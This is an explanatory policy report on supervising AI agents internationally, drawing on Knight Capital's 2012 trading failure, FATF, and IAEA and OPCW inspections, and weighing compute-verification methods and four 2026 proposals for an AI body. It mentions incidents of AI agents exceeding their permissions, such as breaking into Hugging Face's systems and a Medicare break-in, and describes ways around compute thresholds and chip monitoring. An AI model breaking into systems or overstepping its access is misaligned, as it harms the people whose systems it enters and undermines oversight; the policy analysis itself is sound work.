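The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers because a technician had missed the eighth. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, which the new instructions accidentally switched on. The function kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades and left the firm with nearly $7 billion in unwanted positions. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody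 acted on them. While searching for the fault, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old function there too.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At the average rate that morning, an automatic limit would have stopped the trading in about a second.

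The United States already required brokers to control such risks, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty for breaking the rule. EU rules in force since 2018 are more detailed. A firm must test a trading program away from the live market, then introduce it cautiously. Its systems must block orders that are too large or too far from the current price, and it must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Cancelling those orders does not reverse completed trades. In Knight's case, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved.

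Tests before use would transfer least well of these controls. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, contrast conventional trading programs, which carry out fixed strategies, with agents that change their strategy as conditions change. A test of an agent's first strategy is weaker evidence about its next one. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from the main economies, warned in October 2026 that agents may act outside their intended boundaries and that new tools or instructions can change what they do (PYMNTS, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026). Its advice to financial firms consists of 12 non-binding practices, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *From Principles To Practice* (2026).

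Limits transfer better because they do not require anyone to predict what the agent will try. An exchange can also impose them on traders it does not control. Similarly, the Australian supplier could have set its server to accept no more than 20 overwrites an hour from any outside login, without a foreign regulator's help. Limits do less against an agent that breaks in, because it may be able to change them.

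Knight also had a stronger reason to be careful than the trading firm in Singapore. The mistake cost Knight about a third of its capital, forced it to accept a $400 million rescue and led to the loss of its independence within a year. But when an agent overwrites somebody else's files, the owner of those files bears the loss first.

### Why a trading halt is easier

An exchange can halt trading for all firms if one firm's controls fail. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally stops share trading on every exchange for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% does so again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Trading stopped at the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020.

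Trading halts work because orders reach an exchange through a small number of registered members, whom the exchange can identify and shut out. The law specifies who may order a halt and when. A halt also leaves the market in a fairly safe state, since everyone still owns what they owned before and can trade again later.

A trading halt has to cover every connected market. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a five-second pause on the Chicago exchange stopped a plunge in the main share-index futures. But many individual shares kept falling on other exchanges, some to a cent, and regulators later introduced limits that applied across exchanges.

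Agents have no such gateway. They send their requests to millions of websites and private servers, mixed in with requests from ordinary people, and most of those sites cannot tell the two apart. Nobody has the authority to halt all agents, and a sudden halt could leave many jobs half finished. Blocking internet traffic more broadly would do far more damage than most agents do.

A developer's connection to its customers is the closest equivalent to a financial exchange. Every agent that uses a closed model must keep sending requests to it, as the shutdown of Anthropic's newest models in June showed. Authorities could agree in advance when a developer should pause one customer, one tool or a whole model, after letting running agents reach a safe stopping point. Payment companies could similarly hold large transfers by agents. Neither measure would stop an agent that runs on a downloaded model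 and acts without spending money.

### Is finance a better model than nuclear control?

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks financial supervision is a suitable model for AI. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that AI companies cannot restrain themselves, because one that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and that governments face the same problem with each other. She rejects nuclear control as a model because nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities and tests that others could verify, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world.

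She thinks banks resemble AI more closely. They compete across borders, they are connected in real time, and no single bank can contain the danger from terrorist financing. FATF combined common rules, expert reviews and real consequences without waiting decades for governments to ratify a treaty. For AI, she proposes broad norms on the risks everyone already recognises, with criteria based on results rather than technical methods. Independent panels from government and industry would assess both companies and states. Those that complied would gain trust and market access, and the others would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but wants a wider coalition such as the G20 to support it.

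Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* recommends FATF as a model for the G7's talks on AI. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek reprint of a Foreign Affairs article, proposes a standard-setting body based partly on those in finance.

Wagman is right that governments can start without a treaty; FATF issued its first recommendations within a year of its founding. She is also right to judge results, since a rule about today's testing methods could be out of date before a parliament passed it. Her claim that FATF changed behaviour "at scale" is true of legislation but, on FATF's own figures, much less true of supervision, which AI needs most. She concedes that the system is "far from perfect", but a 10% success rate in supervising private firms is a serious weakness in a model for that task.

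Another difficulty is that FATF's current round of reviews runs on a six-year cycle, during which a developer may release dozens of models. Reviews at that pace could assess whether a country's authority is competent, but not whether an agent is safe. Unlike FATF's reviewers, Wagman's panels would also assess companies directly. People from industry would help judge their competitors or former employers, so the panels would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

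The consequences she wants depend on which side needs access to the other. A small country on the grey list needs foreign banks more than they need it. Most countries buy frontier AI from a few American and Chinese companies, so it is doubtful that a bad review would sway either government. The threat would work better on a country like Singapore in the example, because its firms need foreign models and reviewers could ask its authorities why nobody answered Australia's call.

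She also overstates the contrast with nuclear weapons. Agents are spread across ordinary commercial servers, as she says, and watching their customers and transactions resembles the work of a bank. But developers train the most capable models in a small number of very large data centres, which are expensive, hard to hide and dependent on specialised chips. For these facilities, the experience of weapons inspectors may be more relevant than that of bank supervisors.

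## Would inspections like those for nuclear and chemical weapons work for AI?

Inspections like these could eventually work for the training of large AI models, which ties up thousands of specialised chips for months, but they would reveal very little about what an agent does for a customer day to day. Arms-control inspectors carry out verification, which means checking that a state or company does what it has promised rather than taking its word for it. They can do this because nuclear material and chemical plants are physical things that stay in one place for a while, which in AI is true only of the hardware.

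### How nuclear inspectors work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports to the United Nations, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Under the usual agreement, a government declares all its nuclear material and sends the agency the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors then visit, count the containers and compare the plant's records with the government's reports. They seal containers that should stay closed, so on the next visit they mainly need to check that the seals are unbroken. They also measure a random sample of the material. They investigate if a seal is broken, material is missing or somebody refuses to let them in.

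The IAEA plans this work around the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb, and the time a state would need to turn that material into bomb parts. The quantities and conversion times below come from the agency's 2022 glossary, and the detection goals from the 2001 edition. The agency now makes a separate plan for each country, so the goals are only a rough guide to how often it visits.

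| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a principle that the time taken to detect a diversion of nuclear material should roughly match the time needed to convert that material into weapon components. By that standard, a month is too long to detect a diversion of plutonium metal.

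Suppose inspectors are sampling a store of 200 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. A government that wanted 8 kg would have to empty four of them. The IAEA calculates how many cans to test as n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of cans, D is the number that would have to be empty, and β is the risk the agency will accept of missing the diversion. For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1 and the inspectors must test 88 cans. For a 20% chance, which the agency treats as low, 11 are enough.

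All of this tests only what a government has declared. After undeclared nuclear activities were discovered in some countries, the IAEA began a programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which governments give inspectors more information and wider access.

The countries with the most nuclear weapons are largely exempt from nuclear inspections. In the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom, inspectors cover only selected facilities that those governments have volunteered, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Most frontier AI developers are American or Chinese, so an AI agreement with the same exemption would miss nearly all of the largest training runs.

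### What would be the significant quantity for AI?

The nearest equivalent for AI is a threshold for the number of computing operations used to train a model, such as the 10^26 in California's law. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes that inspections cover only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months.

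A rough calculation gives AI's equivalent of conversion time. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of that size running at 40% of its top speed would reach California's threshold in 29 days. One a tenth of the size would take over nine months. Monthly visits, as for plutonium, would therefore catch most training runs that reach the threshold before they finished.

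Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as in 1945, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes several ways around a computing-power threshold. A developer can train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit. An inspector watching the chips would notice the large model's training, but a law that covers only models on sale would not apply to it. Developers can also improve an existing model with further training that typically takes less than 1% of the original computing power, which is too little for inspectors to track.

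*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that limiting large training runs is a substitute for the real aim of banning dangerous AI. Nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to write a ban that inspectors could check. The paper proposes excluding computers that could not support a large training run, such as personal computers, and then verifying that nobody is using the rest for one.

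### Inspecting private companies without taking their secrets

Chemical weapons inspections are a closer precedent in one respect, because they routinely cover private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons completely, but many of their ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts must declare this to their government, which informs the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors then check that the plants are doing what the companies declared.

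A treaty binds states, so each government has to impose the treaty's requirements on its own companies. The American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* do this under a 1998 act that lets the government require private firms to submit declarations and admit inspectors. In an article on the OPCW's 3,000th industry inspection, Diplomat Magazine reported that there were 241 such inspections a year and that more than 80 countries had plants open to inspection.

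Chemical companies feared that inspectors would carry off their trade secrets. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* therefore limits what inspectors may do, and it binds governments as strongly as the treaty's main articles, according to an American government *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Its main protections are these:

- Inspectors may ask only for information they need, and may not record anything unrelated that they happen to see.
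- The host government can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection.
- Sensitive plans and photographs can stay under lock and key at the plant.
- The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance with the treaty.
- Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

Government escorts are another safeguard. India's National Authority CWC, which handles the Chemical Weapons Convention in India, expects escorts to protect the plant's confidential information during the visit.

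An AI developer would have more to lose from inspections than a chemical company. A chemical inspector looks for a forbidden substance and can usually ignore the recipe for a permitted one. To check how a company trained a model, inspectors may need its code, data and weights, which are its most valuable secrets and can be copied as files. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex says that the OPCW is not liable if one of its staff leaks a secret. The OPCW can discipline the person responsible, but that would not satisfy a developer whose weights had reached a competitor.

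Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the evidence on small computing clusters that both sides would help to secure, though these have yet to be built. Inspectors would learn whether the developer had kept to the rules but would not take the model away. American law already applies a similar principle to chemical weapons inspections by forbidding inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

The chemical weapons treaty also lets a member demand an inspection at short notice, almost anywhere in another member's territory. No government demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years. This is discouraging for AI, because routine visits to declared sites would miss a secret data centre.

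### What could be verified, and how soon?

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 hardware-based methods of monitoring AI, verifying claims about it and enforcing limits on it. He rated each as usable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. The table groups the main methods by what they would verify.

| What to verify | Proposed method | Readiness (Ansari) | Main weakness |
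|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A register of advanced chips, and signals that show where each one is | Near-term | Chips give off no radiation, so smuggled ones are hard to find |
| Data centres | Visits, electricity readings and infrared images | Visits and basic power monitoring usable now | Power use does not show what the chips are computing |
| Rented computing power | Cloud companies' records and identity checks on customers | Records usable now, identity checks near-term | Customers can split a job between several companies |
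| Large training runs | Meters inside chips, and replaying parts of the training | Needs research | Methods remain unproven at the scale of frontier training |
| Use of trained models | Secure hardware that certifies which program ran | Needs research | It cannot show whether the model's action was right |

These are one author's ratings, drawn from published work and not from tests of his own. Classified projects may also be further ahead.

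Locating chips is one of the more practical ideas. A trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. However, the method doesn't show what a chip is computing, and it can't locate a chip that never replies.

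Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, because they charge for them. Governments could require reports on the largest customers. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions. Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs could be false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were AI training, software that was 95% accurate on both kinds of job would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 50 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when customers disguise their activity.

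Customers can also stay below a reporting threshold by splitting a training run into smaller jobs. The open model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, which could in theory be divided into 58 jobs of 10^22 each. Some bank customers split deposits for the same reason. Cloud companies could detect split training runs by comparing records, but a developer with its own data centre would not appear in those records.

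To verify the training itself, engineers could build meters into chips to count operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Alternatively, the developer could save copies of the model at intervals and record which data it used between them. A verifier would then repeat the training between a few of these copies and check that it leads from one to the next. Current versions of this method are not provably secure, so a developer might be able to fake the records.

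Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters need between 18 months and four years of development, then another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun when his study appeared in April 2026, the meters would be in place between late 2031 and early 2034. They are enforceable because very few companies can manufacture advanced chips, an advantage he expects to fade between about 2032 and 2036. His dates are rough, but they leave little time for delay.

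Ansari argues that it would be enough for tampering with a chip to leave evidence, as it does with a nuclear seal, so inspectors might not need tamper-proof chips. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip but would struggle to do so on thousands. A hidden weakness added at the factory would be more serious, because every chip in the batch would have it.

Baker and colleagues combine the technical methods with three that rely on people: protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence services. A large training project employs many people, any of whom might report a violation. These three methods could start soonest because they need no new technology, but it is hard to know how well they would work against a government that intimidates its engineers. The researchers conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules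 on large-scale AI with confidence, although developers could probably get around the chip-based methods and external sensors until research improves them. The paper has not been peer reviewed and covers only large-scale use.

The most serious objection to inspections is that large training runs may stop needing large data centres, which could leave inspectors without an obvious site to visit. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much bigger, and it is unclear whether the method would work for them.

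### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors would have to check surprisingly few chips, as long as the country's declaration is complete. Suppose 1% of the declared chips are doing forbidden work and a check always reveals it. One random check then has a 99% chance of finding nothing, and n checks have a 0.99^n chance of finding nothing. For a 95% chance of catching at least one misused chip, 1 − 0.99^n must reach 0.95, which takes 299 checks. The total number of chips makes little difference. The IAEA's formula gives 296 checks for 10,000 chips and 300 for 100,000.

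The number of checks inspectors need depends heavily on how many chips are misused and how reliably a check recognises misuse. If one chip in a thousand is doing forbidden work, inspectors need 2,995 checks for a 95% chance of detecting it. If 1% of chips are misused but a check recognises misuse only half the time, they need 598. A large training run is hard to hide among declared chips because it needs so many. Reaching 10^26 operations within a year would take about 8,000 H100s. If a country had declared 100,000 H100s, 36 checks would have a 95% chance of hitting one used for the run.

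An operator could also switch a chip to a permitted job in seconds, before an inspector reached it, whereas plutonium can't be changed into something else that quickly. Inspectors would therefore have to check a reliable record of the chip's past work.

These numbers apply only to declared chips. If the country has another 20,000 in a building that is missing from its list, inspectors who sample from the list won't find them, however many checks they make. They would need other evidence, such as customs records, unexplained heat or a tip from an engineer.

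Inspectors also can't tell from the numbers what an agent does on a permitted chip. The chips in Ireland that ran the model behind the trading firm's agent would have passed every check, because they were where they should have been and were running a permitted model. A chip does the same kind of calculation whether the model's output leads an agent to overwrite a file or keep it. The command was harmful because the two files were not duplicates, and an inspector could have learned that only by examining the files.

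### What researchers make of the nuclear comparison

Many calls for an international AI agency take the IAEA as their model. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their authors commonly see these likenesses:

- Both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs and could transform societies.
- Both have peaceful and military uses and matter to the balance of power.
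- Both could cause harm on a global scale.
- Both depend on a physical input that a few suppliers control, either nuclear material or advanced chips.

According to the same literature, AI differs from such weapons because it is software, it changes much faster, and private companies lead its development, which is also one of Wagman's objections. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about how dangerous nuclear weapons are. Researchers generally reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole because most of its uses are civilian.

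Supporters of the comparison between chips and uranium also acknowledge its limits. Chips are harder to detect than uranium, and a trained model can be copied, unlike nuclear material. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it is too late to control the model through the chips that trained it.

Most of the reviewed analyses of an "IAEA for AI" emphasise such limits, and many argue against copying any single institution. An earlier paper by Baker is more hopeful, arguing that if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare early, they could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before.

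Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it shows what to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead would probably fail for the same reason. But the review included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations, so it probably leaves out many researchers who find the comparison unhelpful and does not show how opinion divides across the field.

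### What could inspectors do for supervision?

Inspectors could help most with supervising large-scale development. They could already visit declared data centres and compare the number of chips with the owner's records. With better tools, they could check that a training run had stayed within an agreed limit. They could also confirm that the model a developer deploys widely is the one it submitted for safety tests, which would give foreign governments more reason to trust the test results.

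Tests inside AI companies fall somewhere in between. Before the Hugging Face attack, an inspector could have checked that the test was isolated from the internet, much as the IAEA checks a seal, and an independent monitor on the network might have recorded the first forbidden connection in May. That check would have helped little in the Medicare case, because that agent presumably had permission to use the web. After either incident, inspectors with a right of entry could have secured the records before anyone deleted them.

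Inspections are too slow to supervise the everyday conduct of agents, and they target the wrong systems. A monthly visit would probably have missed even the three-day attack on Hugging Face, and an agent that handles one company's files uses far too little computing power to reach any threshold for inspection. Authorities would still need limits, logs and working stop controls, all of which can be introduced without a new generation of chips.

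## Which international body could do the supervising?

No existing international body could supervise AI agents, and a new one would probably do only part of the job. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI, but neither can demand a company's logs or order it to stop an agent. China and 28 other countries founded an organisation in July 2026, largely to help poorer countries use AI. Between September and early December, political leaders and researchers made four proposals for something stronger.

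### What international bodies do

In other fields, international bodies assess scientific evidence, set standards, audit governments, verify promises, respond to emergencies and occasionally punish. Few of these jobs have a holder in AI:

| Function | Who does it in another field | Who comes closest for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
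| Set standards | ICAO for aviation, the Basel Committee for banks | The ITU for identifying agents, the network of government institutes for test methods |
| Audit governments | ICAO, FATF | Nobody |
| Verify what states and companies do | IAEA, OPCW | Nobody worldwide; the European Commission for models on the EU market |
| Respond to emergencies | IAEA, World Health Organization | No common body, only contacts between individual governments |
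| Punish | UN Security Council | Nobody worldwide; national authorities and the EU |

International bodies rarely punish anyone themselves. ICAO and FATF publish warnings and leave governments and banks to act on them. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, whose sanctions bind every UN member. The IAEA's board reported Iran in February 2006, and the council imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December. The United States and China can both veto sanctions, so this route would hardly work against the two countries where most frontier developers are based.

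The emergency function matters most while an agent is still running, and governments once set one up within months for nuclear accidents. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing for more than two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification that September, and it took effect a month later. It requires the state where an accident happens to immediately notify any country the radiation may reach, either directly or through the IAEA.

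A similar treaty for AI agents could have required the United States to warn Australia about the Medicare break-in. But American officials can pass on only what they know, and no federal law required OpenAI to tell them. The treaty would first have to require each country to make its developers report such incidents to the government.

### One organisation or several?

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four bodies that governments could create:

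- **A Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts together to agree on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is.
- **An Advanced AI Governance Organisation** would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor whether they do.
- **A Frontier AI Collaborative**, run by governments and companies together, would develop or acquire advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it.
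- **An AI Safety Project** would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models that they need for work on safety.

Only the governance organisation would supervise anyone. The collaborative might even make supervision harder, because it would spread powerful models more widely, a risk that Ho and colleagues recognise.

Governments could try to combine these tasks in one organisation. OpenAI's founders suggested an "IAEA for superintelligence" in 2023, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the search for a single institution had faded within a year. The paper predicts a "regime complex" instead, a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge of the others. Climate policy works this way, with a scientific panel, several treaties, separate funds and coalitions of cities.

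The paper prefers this arrangement because work on science, access and military uses can go ahead at the same time in separate bodies. Each body can have the members that suit its task, so a small group can move quickly on one problem while every country discusses another. Governments can also start with voluntary agreements where a treaty would be impossible. But several bodies may leave gaps or duplicate work, and a government that dislikes one body's rules can turn to another or found a rival. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left its governance badly fragmented.

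The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues for putting the UN at the centre of AI governance. Most of its contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes, although one of its two leaders was a Cambridge researcher. They regard fragmentation as part of the problem because the risks of AI affect every country and none can contain them alone. To show the urgency, they cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from an OECD monitor based on news reports, so some of the increase probably reflects greater press interest.

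The best body to supervise AI agents depends on the function. Several bodies can study the same risk, and their disagreements may be useful. Competing standards are inconvenient, but a company can meet the stricter one. Emergency warnings need a single point of contact, because an official who finds a strange login at night has no time to work out which of five organisations to call.

### What the United Nations has built

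A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals for three years. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. They write a yearly report and shorter briefs, such as the one on the Hugging Face attack, but under the resolution they must not prescribe policy or cover military AI.

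The panel depends on outsiders for evidence. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, encouraging experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to work with the panel. He can only encourage them, because the panel has no right to see a company's records.

The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, which companies, researchers and campaigners also attend. The resolution scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The chairs produce a non-binding summary of the discussion.

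Biometric Update reports that the General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026 to build political support before the second dialogue in May 2027. The agenda includes how to identify and secure autonomous systems and hold them to account. An informal plenary does not adopt resolutions, so governments that want a new institution would still need a formal vote to open negotiations. The two meetings could at least show how many governments support creating one.

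### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. Writing the following month, Ramos counts 38 members in *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*. Some may have joined after the ceremony.

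Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, describes WAICO's mandate in general terms, as promoting cooperation and global governance and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The report mentions no power to inspect companies, certify governments or investigate incidents. Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, describes WAICO as supporting innovation and the use of AI in developing countries. The Bengali version of her essay adds that it will invest in infrastructure and transfer technology. By her description, WAICO resembles the Frontier AI Collaborative much more than the governance organisation.

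Opinions of WAICO differ sharply. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, and that Kazakhstan's president thinks it could become a leading institution. Ramos thinks it institutionalizes a divided world. She points out that all its founding members are partners in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of construction and investment abroad. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents a September statement by G20 innovation ministers as the start of an American response, although China's representatives also agreed to it.

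WAICO could still become useful for supervision. Many of its members are likely to run Chinese models, including openly released ones that no developer can switch off. Those members would have good reason to ask Chinese developers for prompt incident reports, particularly because Moonshot AI reported its own case months late. Joining WAICO also doesn't seem to exclude a country from other efforts, since Kazakhstan's president signed the European-led appeal for an international institution two months after his country joined.

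### Four proposals side by side

That appeal was the first of the four proposals. The leaders of Finland and Norway published it with 20 other signatories on 21 September (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN treaty (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a body to oversee the containment of models that can hack. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026) summarises their letter. Finally, on 3 December, Trager, an Oxford researcher who also worked on the 2023 list of institutions, published his plan for a standard-setting organisation.

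| | Call for Control | Singapore's convention | Scientists' letter | Trager's organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Set standards, enable verification, convene states when models cross capability thresholds | Agree on principles and safeguards, possibly with a body for technical standards | Set containment standards, keep an incident registry | Set safety standards, certify states that meet them, name those that do not |
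| Legal basis | Open | UN treaty | Open | Declaration by a summit or by ministers |
| Powers | Open | Whatever governments write into the treaty | Independent oversight; enforcement left open | No inspections of companies; members restrict AI trade with states that fail |
| Members | UN member states | UN member states | Open | States that choose to join |
| Time to build | No date given | No date given | No date for the body; companies should act at once | Months, by Trager's estimate |

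Past international agreements give a rough idea of the missing dates. The IAEA began work in July 1957, about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it. The UN's climate convention entered into force about three years after the first round of negotiations.

### Negotiate, or enforce the law that exists?

The signatories of the Call for Control ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution, which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). They also want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

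The text is more tentative than that comparison suggests. It does not contain the word "binding", although Garekar describes it as a call for binding oversight. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal creates no agency or compulsory tests and does not say which thresholds would bring governments together. This vagueness may have made it easier to sign. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the appeal by late October.

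A body that convenes states when a model crosses a capability threshold would need a way to find out that the model had crossed it. Developers currently rate their own models. OpenAI, for example, uses levels called High and Critical for hacking ability. Capability thresholds would also not cover an ordinary agent whose permissions were set carelessly.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, criticises the Call in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argues that politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology. A world agreement would take years to negotiate, he says, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He argues that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and the laws against hacking. In his view, the reckless behaviour would soon end if executives faced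 prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

The laws Spielkamp wants to enforce have gaps where the 2026 incidents happened. The EU's AI Act excludes models that companies use only for research before release, and American hacking law mainly covers intentional access. Australia would not have learned of the Medicare break-in through a fine in Brussels, even a perfectly enforced one. Spielkamp does have a point about priorities, because Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call seven weeks after the European Commission, which she leads, gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. But governments can enforce existing laws and negotiate a treaty at the same time, since the officials who investigate companies are rarely the ones who negotiate treaties.

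### Would a treaty come too late?

A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and creates institutions, and leaves the detailed duties to later agreements, usually called protocols. Balakrishnan presented it as one of several options. He thinks it is too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the United States and China and the money at stake. He therefore wants safeguards that keep pace with it, including rigorous tests before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave.

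He also said a new institution might be necessary, and cited the ITU and the IAEA as examples. Biometric Update interprets this as two jobs, technical standards and verification, which would need different institutions. He would begin with scientific cooperation on comparable test methods and cross-border incident reporting.

The obvious objection to a treaty is that it could take too long. Negotiators began work on the climate convention in February 1991, and it took effect in March 1994. Binding limits on emissions came only with the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in 2005, 14 years after the talks began. The Council of Europe's AI convention has also moved slowly, with one ratification after two years.

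Some treaties have moved much faster. Governments agreed on a framework convention for the ozone layer in 1985 and on binding limits two and a half years later, in the Montreal Protocol. The text of the nuclear notification treaty was ready five months after the accident. Both had a narrow subject, and a few companies made most of the chemicals that harmed the ozone layer and could develop substitutes. A treaty that covered only warnings about agents would be similarly narrow, while one that tried to settle every limit on autonomous systems would probably take as long as the climate negotiations.

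Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators from many parties, supports Singapore's idea and wants the General Assembly to pass a resolution that starts negotiations. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration. The negotiators would have to decide whether one country must accept another's safety tests, and whether the new institution could enforce anything itself.

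### Would a new body repeat existing work?

The scientists' proposal is the narrowest of the four. They want developers to start by keeping the most advanced models under independent oversight and on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. The international body would write containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of serious incidents, which it should eventually make public. The scientists also want organisations that build or test models capable of hacking to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on the rest of the proposal.

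A real air gap would have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face's systems in July. It would have been less practical for the agent in the Medicare case, which was doing online research, although testers could have given it stored copies of web pages. A developer eventually has to connect any model it wants to sell, so containment gives evaluators time but does not remove the danger.

Critics could reasonably say that the body would repeat work already under way. The EU has its AI Act, which Virkkunen considers sufficient, the OECD has its reporting framework, and the ITU is working on ways to monitor and suspend agents. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies met in Paris on 9 November and pledged to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. A developer might soon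 have to send similar reports to half a dozen offices, and writing them may take engineers away from fixing the fault.

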